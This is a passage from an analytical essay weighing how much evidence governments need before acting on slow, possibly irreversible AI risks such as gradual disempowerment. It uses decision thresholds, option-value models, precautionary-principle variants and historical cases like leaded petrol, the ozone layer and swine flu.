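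Narayanan and Kapoor's own research could produce an observation that helps tell the two views apart. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early-warning system that detects when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. They say that crossing such a threshold would be a much harder test of their claims about slow institutions. For example, agents might become able to do nearly all of a bookkeeper's work reliably. Narayanan and Kapoor would have been right about that field if most firms still employed bookkeepers ten years later, and badly wrong if most firms had stopped within two years.

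The normal-technology authors also expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They reason that chess rewards enormous amounts of calculation, but in forecasting a good team may already be close to the limit of what anyone can predict.

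Researchers can already test the forecasting prediction, at least roughly. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters still beat the best language model on its ForecastBench test, with a Brier score of 0.081 to the model's 0.101 (lower is better). Extending the trend, it projected a tie around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. A tie would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted only that AI would not do meaningfully *better*, and many of the test's questions concern prices and statistics, not geopolitics. A clear AI lead on questions about elections and wars would count against them, provided both sides had agreed beforehand which tools the human team could use. Otherwise the team could consult the AI it was competing with, which would make it very unlikely to lose.

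Persuasion is harder to test. Some of the people studied in *Who's in Charge?* acted against their own interests after talking to Claude, but the study did not compare Claude with trained human persuaders. Experimenters also cannot ethically talk people into giving away their savings. A contest against untrained people, with a few dollars at stake, would provide only suggestive evidence.

Both predictions have the merit of being testable, but Narayanan and Kapoor aimed them at people who expect superintelligence. Gradual disempowerment requires only that AI do most work well enough and more cheaply than people. AI could do that without forecasting or persuading better than the best people, so Kulveit and colleagues could still be right even if both predictions held for another 20 years.

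Structural-risk theorists have published nothing as easy to score, but their theory could support similar predictions. They expect people to become less able to check AI as they rely on it more, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervision to become a large part of people's jobs. An auditor could test these expectations by planting known errors in an agency's AI recommendations and counting how many officials catch each year.

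Suppose structural-risk theorists predicted that the share of errors caught would fall by at least a third within five years in most such agencies. Suppose also that this outcome had a probability of 0.6 if their view is right and 0.2 if the normal-technology view is right. If it happened, the likelihood ratio would be 3, and a 10 per cent estimate that the structural-risk view is right would rise to 25 per cent. If it did not, the ratio would be 0.5 (0.4/0.8), and the estimate would fall to about 5 per cent. Either result would change the estimate far more than another year of stable employment would.

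That test would cover people's ability to supervise AI, but not whether institutions stop serving people they no longer need. To examine that, political scientists could identify the regions where AI has reduced income from work the most, and compare what residents want with what their governments do. The structural view implies that officials would begin to ignore these residents. Officials might instead give them more attention if they are angry and the region is closely contested. Even a clear result would not show how a government would behave if it needed hardly anyone's work, because these regions would still be part of a country full of workers and taxpayers.

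## How much evidence is enough when harm may be permanent

Governments will probably have to decide how to respond to slow AI risks before such tests give clear results. Whether weak evidence is enough depends on how much harm would come from acting needlessly and how much from failing to act when action was needed. Philosophers of science made this point about laboratory research long before anyone applied it to AI.

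### Inductive risk

Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that this judgment must depend on how serious a mistake would be. Someone who certifies that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should be much surer than someone who certifies a batch of belt buckles. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question.

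Inductive risk is philosophers' term for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Some of Rudner's critics thought scientists should only report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, replies that scientists take such risks well before they have a result to report. Her main example is a 1978 study in which Dow Chemical toxicologists fed dioxin to rats to see whether it caused cancer. Experts have examined the same slides of rat livers three times and counted different numbers of tumours. In the 1990 review, which the paper industry had requested, seven pathologists could not agree and decided by majority vote, and Maine then relaxed its dioxin rules.

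Calling every borderline growth harmless makes a pathologist more likely to leave the public unprotected, while calling every one a cancer makes industry more likely to pay for needless rules. A larger study would reduce both errors, but Douglas reports that a two-year study of only 200 rats cost about $3 million. That study had 50 rats at each dose, too few to detect a dose that gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred.

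Researchers who measure slow AI harms must make similar choices, such as deciding when software that advises an official has in effect taken over her decision. A strict definition will miss some real losses of influence, and a loose one will count harmless conveniences as losses. Any probability given to a minister therefore already depends on somebody's view of which error is worse.

Inductive risk affects the standard of evidence but not the burden of proof. If Rudner is right, Narayanan and Kapoor can leave the burden where they put it, but to set how strong the case for restriction must be, they need to say how bad the harm would be and whether anyone could repair it.

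### A rule for acting early

A simple model shows the trade-off between acting now and waiting. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *p* that a slow harm is coming. It can act now, at a cost *c*, and prevent the harm. If it waits and the harm is real, there is a probability *s* that a warning will arrive while people can still respond. The government can then prevent the harm, but at *k* times the original cost. If no such warning arrives, society suffers a loss *L*. If the harm was never coming, the government loses nothing by waiting.

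The expected cost of waiting is therefore *p* × [*skc* + (1 − *s*)*L*], and the government should act now if

*p* > *c* / [*skc* + (1 − *s*)*L*].

Suppose early action costs 1, late action costs 2 and the permanent loss is 100. If a usable warning is certain to come, the threshold is 1/2, so the government should act early only if the harm is more likely than not. The size of the loss doesn't matter here, because the government can always prevent it. If the chance of a usable warning is 90 per cent, the threshold falls to 1/(1.8 + 10), or about 8.5 per cent. At 50 per cent, it falls to 1/(1 + 50), or about 2 per cent.

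Two people could therefore agree about how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and what prevention costs, and still disagree about whether to act, because one trusts the warning system more. Normal-technology authors trust it more than structural-risk theorists do.

Even a 1 per cent chance that the warning will not arrive lowers the threshold from 50 to 34 per cent. Someone who cannot decide whether the chance of a warning is 100 or 50 per cent should use the average, 75 per cent, which gives a threshold of just under 4 per cent. Normal-technology authors therefore need to show that a usable warning will almost certainly come, not just that it probably will, or that the loss would be much smaller than 100.

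They do argue that the loss would be smaller, since they expect societies to repair most of the harm. If *L* is only 10, the threshold with a 50 per cent chance of warning rises from 2 to 17 per cent. Resilience also raises the threshold by lowering *L*. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor follow the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, who consider precaution poorly suited to AI because its risks are hard to identify before deployment. But resilience can lower *L* only where people know how to prepare, and they don't yet know how to prepare for a slow loss of influence.

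Nobody knows *p* reliably, but a government only needs to know whether *p* is above the threshold for action. If the threshold is 50 per cent, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction (0.38 per cent) and the AI experts' (3 per cent) both fall below it, so the choice between them doesn't affect the decision. If the threshold is 2 per cent, action is justified on the experts' estimate but not on the superforecasters'.

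### When early action does damage or fails

A cost of 1 for early action is too low if the action could itself do lasting harm. In their 2026 reply to Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that treating AI as an abnormal technology could permanently expand government power over what people may build and publish. Their historical examples differ on how permanent such powers are. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some, but courts and later officials rolled those restrictions back. The FBI's surveillance, however, grew after terrorists began using dynamite, and Americans accepted it.

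Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance that early restriction causes a permanent loss as bad as the one it is meant to prevent, perhaps by leaving a few companies and officials in control of AI. That adds 0.04 × 100 = 4 to the expected loss from acting early, raising it from 1 to 5. If the expected loss from acting late is still twice as large, it is now 10.

| Chance of a usable warning | Threshold if early action costs 1 | Threshold if early action costs 5 |
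|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 8.5% | 26% |
| 50% | 2% | 9% |

Accounting for this danger roughly triples the required probability in the middle row and more than quadruples it in the bottom row. This gives normal-technology authors a good reason to ask for more evidence before a government adopts a licensing system than before it adopts a reporting rule. But a government with only an even chance of being warned should still act on a 10 per cent risk.

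Narayanan and Kapoor would object to putting a number on *c*. They reject cost-benefit calculations about AI, partly because they see no way to quantify the harm of violating their liberal principle. The calculation is still useful to someone who agrees with them, because it shows how large *c* would have to be to change the conclusion. If *c* were 20, a fifth of the permanent loss, the thresholds would be about 43 per cent with a 90 per cent chance of warning and about 29 per cent with a 50 per cent chance.

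The rule also assumes that early action works. If it works with probability *q*, and the government can try again after a failure when a warning comes, the threshold is divided by *q*. If early action costs 1 and works half the time, a threshold of 8.5 per cent rises to 17 per cent, and one of 2 per cent rises to 4 per cent.

Failure is much worse if it uses up the only chance, for instance because voters will not support a second attempt. The condition for acting now becomes

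*p* > *c* / [*skc* + (*q* − *s*)*L*].

If the early policy and the warning are both 90 per cent reliable, the threshold is 1/1.8, or 56 per cent. If the policy is only 80 per cent reliable, the denominator is negative, and early action is not worthwhile even when the harm is certain. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that a defence based on keeping AI scarce is brittle. The complaint applies less to a series of small measures, because if one fails, the next can still go ahead.

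### The value of waiting

Economists have studied a similar problem since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that it can be better to postpone an irreversible step. The value of the information gained by waiting is called option value, or more exactly quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates it with a forest that a government could clear for farming.

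Suppose that clearing the forest now is worth 120. Preserving it is worth 200 if its plants turn out to be valuable and 20 if they don't. If both outcomes are equally likely, preservation is worth 110 on average, so an official who had to choose today would clear the forest. But if she can wait for botanists to study the plants, and clearing the forest later is worth 100, she will preserve it if the plants are valuable and clear it if they aren't. Waiting is then worth (200 + 100)/2 = 150 on average. The option value is 30, the difference between this and the 120 from clearing now. If the botanists could learn nothing, waiting would be worth only 110, and she should clear the forest at once.

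Irreversibility can be a reason to wait as well as a reason to act early, so the argument does not automatically favour caution about technology. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, describes both cases in environmental policy. A power company cannot recover the money it spends on expensive equipment to clean its smoke, which is a reason to wait before requiring the equipment. But greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, so there is also reason to act before they accumulate. According to Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, sunk costs and inflexible politics often have a larger effect than permanent environmental damage.

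That result favours restricting less, but it comes from environmental problems, where people who regret a policy can usually still vote to change it. Structural-risk theorists fear that people will lose that ability. For AI, option value favours postponing whichever step is harder to undo. That step could be a licensing law that powerful companies will lobby to keep, the release of an open-weight model, or an agency's decision to dismiss the last employees who know how to do its work without software.

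Pindyck also shows how much the weight given to a distant harm depends on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which economists reduce the value of future costs and benefits. At 2 per cent a year, $100 in 50 years is worth about $37 today, and at 4 per cent about $14. If the permanent loss of 100 in the rule shrinks to 37 or 14 and nothing else changes, the threshold with an even chance of warning rises from 2 per cent to 5 or 12.5 per cent. Interest rates are a reasonable guide for comparing sums of money, but they can't settle the moral question of whether people's say in their own government matters less because they will lose it in 2075.

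### Whether people learn by waiting or by using AI

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply option value to AI and conclude that society should adopt it gradually. In their model, AI speeds up economic growth but may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some industries that have adopted it by then cannot stop using it. They give the example of schools, which may be unable to remove language models from classrooms even after everyone agrees that the models harm learning.

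In one version of the model, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20 per cent. If it is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the industries using AI then cannot stop using it. The best path to full adoption takes about 40 years if AI raises yearly growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent, but almost 60 years if AI raises it to 3.8 per cent. The second path is slower because a more powerful technology does more damage when people misuse it, and because a short delay matters less when the benefits will keep growing.

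Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies will adopt AI too quickly if they bear only part of the damage it causes. They suggest letting industries use AI freely where it could do little harm while the more dangerous ones wait, a much milder policy than a general pause.

The numbers are illustrative. The 20 per cent comes from doubling the median answer in a survey about existential risk. The calculation also rests on the assumptions that a year without disaster is evidence of lower risk and that people learn about the danger simply because time passes. By Bayes' theorem, 20 quiet years would lower the estimate from 20 to about 8 per cent, and 40 would lower it to about 3. But if a disaster took a century on average to appear, 20 quiet years would lower the estimate only to 17 per cent. People facing a slow harm would have longer to prepare but would learn much less from each quiet year.

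Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the assumption about learning and reaches nearly the opposite recommendation. If people discover harms only by using AI, they learn nothing by waiting, and faster adoption reveals those harms sooner.

Suppose that using AI fully for one period brings a benefit of 1 and, if AI is harmful, does damage of 4, and that the next period counts for 90 per cent as much. A government that could learn nothing should allow AI only if the chance of harm is below 25 per cent. If use reveals any harm and the government can then withdraw AI, it should allow it up to a chance of about 39 per cent, because the information is worth an expected loss at the start. (Two formulas in the 2024 draft contain misprints, so these figures come from solving the model again.)

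If a government cannot withdraw AI, how much use it should allow depends on how likely it thinks harm is. A government that puts the chance of harm at 20 per cent should allow about 69 per cent of full use and hold back the rest until it knows more. A government that puts the chance at 28 per cent should allow about 42 per cent of full use to learn whether AI is harmful, though it would allow none if it could learn nothing from that use.

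Normal-technology authors can use this model to argue that restrictions keep people ignorant. Gans also gives them a good reason to doubt laboratory tests, which can find a product's direct effects but not what happens once millions of people change their behaviour in response. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a trial and still change society. But the model assumes that full use reveals the harm within one period, early enough to affect the next decision. If a loss of influence takes 30 years to show, people may become dependent on AI long before they discover the harm.

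### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know which changes it needs. By the time they know, other things have come to depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In the early days of the motor car, a British royal commission thought the car's worst problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. The commission could easily have redirected the technology then, but it did not foresee suburbs that nobody could live in without a car.

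The dilemma affects the rule through *k*, the ratio of the cost of acting late to the cost of acting early. Even if a usable warning is certain, the threshold is 1/*k*, which is 50 per cent if late action costs twice as much and 10 per cent if it costs ten times as much. A city that has kept its human caseworkers can stop using benefits software in a week. A city that dismissed them ten years ago would first have to recruit and train new staff, and might find nobody left to teach them.

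Because forecasts are so poor, Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that people can easily correct after a mistake, rather than having governments restrict every new technology early. For AI this could mean keeping some trained staff, avoiding contracts with a single supplier and keeping older procedures working. Such measures lower *k*, which makes it safer to wait for evidence, and they help both normal-technology authors and structural-risk theorists. They also cost money every year, and firms will be tempted to skip them if their rivals do.

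### Versions of the precautionary principle

Many governments have adopted some version of the precautionary principle, the idea that they may act against a danger before scientists have established it. The versions differ so much that a person could sensibly accept one and reject another.

At the 1992 Earth Summit, governments agreed in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept an equivalent principle for AI without changing their position, because Principle 15 doesn't specify how much evidence is enough and still requires measures to be cost-effective.

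The Wingspread statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists drew up in Wisconsin in 1998, is much stronger. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, calls for precautions even where nobody has fully established cause and effect, and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Under it, a company that wanted to automate its offices would have to show that it was not contributing to gradual disempowerment. Nobody could show that today, so the burden of proof alone would block the automation.

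Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. A regulator who keeps a drug off the market until it is proved safe exposes patients to the disease it might have cured. Applying the principle only to the drug overlooks that risk. Restricting AI also carries risks, since a ban could prevent medical discoveries and a licensing system could concentrate power. Sunstein's objection defeats the Wingspread version as a general guide, but not the Rio version, and he accepts narrower principles for catastrophic and irreversible harm.

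Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), also narrows the idea. He thinks people should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, but only under conditions that he takes from the philosopher John Rawls:

- They have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

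Gardiner adds that the feared outcomes must be realistic, not merely imagined. Narayanan and Kapoor's own criticism of forecasts does much to satisfy the condition about probabilities. But many people, particularly those who are ill or poor, care deeply about what AI could add to their lives. And if both restriction and inaction could lead to an unbearable concentration of power, the principle does not favour either. Gardiner's version is therefore a better fit for a proposal to keep people in charge of courts or armies, where the gains from full automation are modest, than for a halt to AI research.

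In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel replies to Sunstein that precautions must be proportional, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that people must hold the remedy to the same standard of evidence as the danger, and may not choose a remedy that their own version of the precautionary principle would forbid. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the remedies that remain.

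Suppose a government decides to act against any credible path to a permanent loss of public influence. Fully automated welfare decisions might be such a path, but so might a lasting licensing system that put three companies in charge of AI. If so, the government could not consistently adopt that system as a remedy. It could still require a human official to decide every welfare appeal, because a later legislature could repeal that law. Steel's reply works well here, although people will still disagree about which paths are credible.

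### Pascal's wager

The rule for acting early is troubling because its threshold falls towards zero as the possible loss grows, so a large enough loss seems to justify drastic action against almost any danger. The seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal used similar reasoning to argue that people should believe in God even if God's existence is unlikely, because the reward for believing would be infinite. In their 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning among people who count extinction as an immeasurable loss because it would prevent all future lives. They add that even a 1 per cent chance of losing billions of lives would seem to justify extreme measures, such as stopping AI development.

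But a 1 per cent chance is not tiny, since people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. It would be a good reason for costly precautions if the estimate had a sound basis, but Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is that it has none. They mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent. They would reserve the word for an estimate about a thousand times lower, or 0.015 per cent. At that probability, and with an even chance of warning, acting now would make sense only if the loss were more than 13,000 times the cost of early action.

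Structural-risk theorists do not need numbers like that. The thresholds of 2 and 9 per cent come from assuming a loss only 100 times as large as a modest early cost, and in the milder version of gradual disempowerment everyone survives. Someone who puts the danger at 10 per cent and sees an even chance of warning can argue for acting now without mentioning future generations. If they put the danger at one in a million, they would need Pascal's reasoning, and should not be persuaded by it.

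The size of a huge loss also matters much less when either choice could lead to it. Suppose, as before, that restriction has a 4 per cent chance of causing the same permanent loss. Multiplying that loss by a million lowers the threshold only from 9 to 7 per cent with an even chance of warning, and from 26 to 23 per cent with a 90 per cent chance of warning, because the loss grows under both choices. The decision then depends on how likely each choice is to lead to the loss.

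This reply does not cover a restriction that carries no such danger, such as a rule that any later government could repeal. If the loss *L* is large enough, the calculation would still support that rule against an invented danger. Gardiner's condition that the danger be realistic is a better safeguard than any limit on *L*, because it requires people to describe how the harm would happen and give some evidence for the steps. Structural-risk theorists have done this for some steps of their argument, but not yet for the claim that the harm would be permanent.

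## What happened when societies waited for proof, and when they did not

The case for acting early depends partly on how often warnings turn out to be right and how often proof arrives in time to act on it. Past disputes over products and technologies give some idea of both, although nobody has kept a neutral record of them.

### Calls for more evidence

In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote this testimony alongside a 1990 paper in which Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action, and a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing California's AI safety bill. They blank out the subjects and ask readers to match each quote to its topic, which is hard to do. They argue that industries facing regulation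 over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate all promoted biased research that cast doubt on the danger, then told the public it was too soon to act.

The doctor's standard was reasonable, but the evidence had already met it. Large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and in January 1964 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused it. Singer had a better case about the science, because in 1990 even the United Nations' climate panel expected to wait a decade or more for unmistakable signs of human influence in the temperature record. But carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so if the danger was real, waiting would add to a harm that nobody could quickly undo. Grassl and Metz, in *Climate change*, date the first credible warning to 1897. The evidence is now overwhelming, yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are over 60 per cent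 higher than in 1990. This supports the structural-risk theorists' claim that noticing a danger may not be enough to stop it.

Demanding proof before acting can sometimes protect people. S. J. Green, who had helped British American Tobacco delay regulation as its head of research, went too far when he later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might cause autism, and some campaigners wanted governments to withdraw it as a precaution. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, which protected children from measles, and large studies found no link to autism, as Hansen and Tickner recount in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

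Casper and colleagues also criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article calling for strong evidence before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. Five of its 17 authors had ties to AI businesses that the original version did not disclose. Narayanan was one of the other 12. Undisclosed interests are a good reason to check an argument, but they do not refute it. Companies with something to hide and honest sceptics both ask for more evidence, so the request alone is weak evidence of who is right. Asking what evidence would be enough is more revealing. Narayanan and Kapoor have answered that question about their forecast, but have not said how strong the case for a restriction would have to be.

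### The ozone layer

Governments moved much faster to protect the ozone layer, which screens out ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone there. Nobody had yet measured any damage. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who point out that the prediction led people to look for the damage.

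The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to cut CFCs by about half. Scientists had not yet agreed that CFCs were causing the hole. By 1990 they had, and governments strengthened the treaty to phase out CFCs entirely.

Even this success owed something to luck. The theory had predicted gradual thinning, not a hole. By the early 1980s, estimates of eventual ozone loss had fallen to a fraction of earlier ones, so a government that followed the latest estimate would have relaxed just before the hole appeared. The problem was also unusually easy to fix, because only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs and were able to develop substitutes.

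### Leaded petrol

Refiners began adding lead to petrol in 1923 because it let engines run more efficiently. Scientists questioned its safety from the start. In 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a refinery in New Jersey, and the Surgeon General appointed a committee to investigate. The committee examined about 250 drivers and garage workers, and in 1926 it found no good grounds for a ban. But it warned that longer exposure or wider use might produce different results, and asked the government to keep studying the question. For the next four decades, the industry paid for most of the research.

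In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that Americans carried roughly a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. Congress gave the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to regulate fuel additives in 1970. The agency proposed limits in 1972 but made its final decision only after a court gave it 30 days to do so. On 28 November 1973 it ordered refiners to reduce lead in gasoline in stages, over five years, to an average of half a gram per gallon. Manufacturers sued, and in December 1974 a panel of judges threw out the rule by two votes to one. The full court restored it by five to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

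The strongest evidence against leaded petrol came after the rule. Between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead, the average amount in Americans' blood fell by more than a third. This was powerful evidence that the lead had been coming from petrol, which the industry had long disputed. In 1979 a study linked lead in children's teeth to lower intelligence among children who had no symptoms of poisoning. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, 73 years after it went on sale.

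So the government acted 50 years after the first warning but several years before it had the best evidence, some of which came from the restriction. In Gans's model, people discover a technology's harms by using it, but in this case they learned a great deal from cutting back.

Even the officials who wanted to act underestimated the harm. The court wrote that everyone had between 10 and 40 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, and treated this as ordinary. American health officials now recommend follow-up for a child with about 3.5 micrograms. Experts in the 1970s had no unexposed population for comparison, so they saw harmful levels as normal.

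Replacing lead caused trouble too. Refiners turned to an additive called MTBE, which reduced smog. According to McGarity's *MTBE*, it had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater by the end of the 1990s. McGarity identifies five occasions when Congress or the EPA could have prevented or greatly reduced the damage, and he does not blame an excess of caution.

### What two courts required

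Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive, argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least show that harm was probable. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard the case, disagreed. Congress had let the agency act against emissions that "will endanger" public health, and a hurricane can endanger a town without hitting it. The judges held that a small chance of a great harm could justify a rule, as could a large chance of a smaller harm. The rule for acting early rests on similar reasoning, since it requires a lower probability when the possible loss is greater.

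The court gave four reasons why nobody could offer firm proof about lead:

- The harm might take a lifetime to appear, but cars had emitted lead at the current rate for only 15 to 20 years.
- Everyone breathed the lead, so researchers had no unexposed group to compare people with.
- People also took in lead from food and old paint.
- Experimenters could not ethically poison people to find out.

A slow loss of public influence presents four similar obstacles. It might take decades and affect nearly everyone, and it would be hard to separate from the effects of lobbying or inequality. Researchers also could not ethically test its effects by taking away a town's political power.

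Ethyl also wanted the agency to consider the lead from petrol in isolation. The judges compared this to asking how much harm the fifteenth sleeping pill does in an overdose. If someone's blood contains 30 micrograms of lead from the air and another 30 from food, neither amount would be dangerous alone, but the total is. The same reasoning could apply to AI. If one agency lets software decide appeals, citizens may lose very little influence, but they might lose a great deal if a thousand agencies do the same, and a regulator who judged each case separately could approve them all.

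The ruling did not let officials act on "hunches or wild guesses". The judges also noted that another part of the same law required proof of actual harm before the EPA could start a much more disruptive programme, which forced every state to clean up its air on a fixed timetable. Congress had therefore demanded stronger evidence for the more burdensome policy, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

In 1980 the Supreme Court asked for more evidence from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces and had lowered the limit for benzene in the air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, but OSHA had said it could not estimate the danger at low levels even roughly, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Assessing Regulatory Costs and Benefits*. Instead, it presumed, as a policy, that no amount of a carcinogen was safe unless industry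 could prove otherwise.

The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit. In the lead opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that OSHA had to show it was more likely than not that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million posed a significant risk. OSHA did not have to wait for workers to die, but it could not make industry prove that some level was safe. As rough examples, Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of death clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant.

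In both cases the agency bore the burden of proof, and the main difference was the standard of evidence. The stricter Benzene standard required the agency to show that a significant risk more likely than not existed, though a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm could count as significant. Structural-risk theorists might persuade a court that used the *Ethyl* standard, if a legislature had passed a similar law about AI. They would probably fail the Benzene test today, because they have no measurements from which to estimate the risk.

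OSHA then estimated how many workers would die of leukaemia and adopted the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987. The demand for estimates produced a better-supported rule, but workers spent nine more years under the old limit.

### Restrictions that went wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor take their examples of excessive restriction from information technology, which resembles AI more than petrol does. As they recount in their 2026 reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, US officials restricted exports of encryption software because they feared it would let criminals communicate in secret. The officials also proposed that every product include a "backdoor" so the government could read private messages. The government had lifted most of the export controls by 2000, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

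Lifting the controls did not undo all the damage. To comply with them, companies had built deliberately weak encryption into products for foreign customers, and much software kept supporting it. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still make many websites and browsers use it. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for counting damage that outlasts a restriction as a downside of acting early.

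Their other example is weaker evidence that overreaction does harm. Congress narrowed Senator Feinstein's 1995 bill on bomb-making information before passing it, so the broad ban never took effect. This shows that an alarmed politician may propose far too broad a law, but also that an ordinary legislature can correct the mistake.

Nuclear power is a disputed case. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say that a public backlash is generally thought to have "severely hobbled its potential" in many countries. Others say that excessive caution after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania left the United States dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that the American nuclear industry's troubles were mainly financial and began before the accident. By September 1974, utilities had delayed 57 of the 191 nuclear plants they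 were building or planning, and by November 1975 they had deferred 122. Borrowing had become expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected.

The decline began before the accident, but fear may still have contributed to it, since safety rules and public opposition can also make a plant more expensive. Germany is a clearer example of caution causing serious harm. It closed its last working reactors in 2023 while still burning coal, which kills people through air pollution every year.

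### Counting false alarms

The European Environment Agency published the best-known collection of missed warnings, *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, in 2001. Every case study described a danger that governments had ignored for too long. The editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. For a second volume in 2013, Hansen and Tickner searched for such examples themselves. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm and sorted them as follows.

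| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the danger | 7 |
| Reducing one risk increased another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were a 1977 requirement for warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American regulators' long reluctance to allow irradiated food, a mistaken forecast of a maize disease in 1971, and the swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976. Critics of regulation had often been wrong, since the 28 real dangers in the table include acid rain, second-hand smoke and damage to the ozone layer.

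But 4 out of 88 doesn't measure how often precaution goes wrong, because the cases came largely from a few books by critics of regulation. Nobody has drawn a random sample of precautionary rules. Critics may have padded their lists with weak examples or overlooked needless rules that were too dull to write about. The cases in *Late Lessons* are no more representative, because the editors chose them as missed warnings. So the two collections cannot support Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings.

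Their definition also keeps the number of false alarms low. A case counted only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the suspected danger did not exist, so unsettled cases did not count. False alarms make up 6 per cent of the 64 cases that were real, unsettled or false if every unsettled danger proves real, and 56 per cent if none does. A ban can keep a case unsettled, because it leaves researchers with fewer users to study and less reason to study them.

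Cox (2007) objects in *Regulatory False Positives* that an earlier version of the review used questionable criteria and labelled highly uncertain risks as "real". Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

The definition leaves out remedies that address a real danger but do more harm than good. Criminals do use encryption, so the export controls would not count as a false alarm, however much harm they did. The count shows only how often critics were right that a danger did not exist.

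The swine flu case shows how hard the choice can be at the time. In January 1976 a new flu virus infected soldiers at a base in New Jersey and killed one of them. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford chose to "gamble on the side of caution" and vaccinate everyone. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the campaign after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, because the vaccine seemed to be causing a rare nerve disease in roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 recipients.

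One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The head of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues apparently dismissed the idea during a coffee break, because they thought distribution would take too long. Their concern was reasonable, since vaccines had arrived too late for many people in the 1957 epidemic. But two studies soon suggested that the virus was mild, and a government that had stored the vaccine could have waited for their results.

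### Social media

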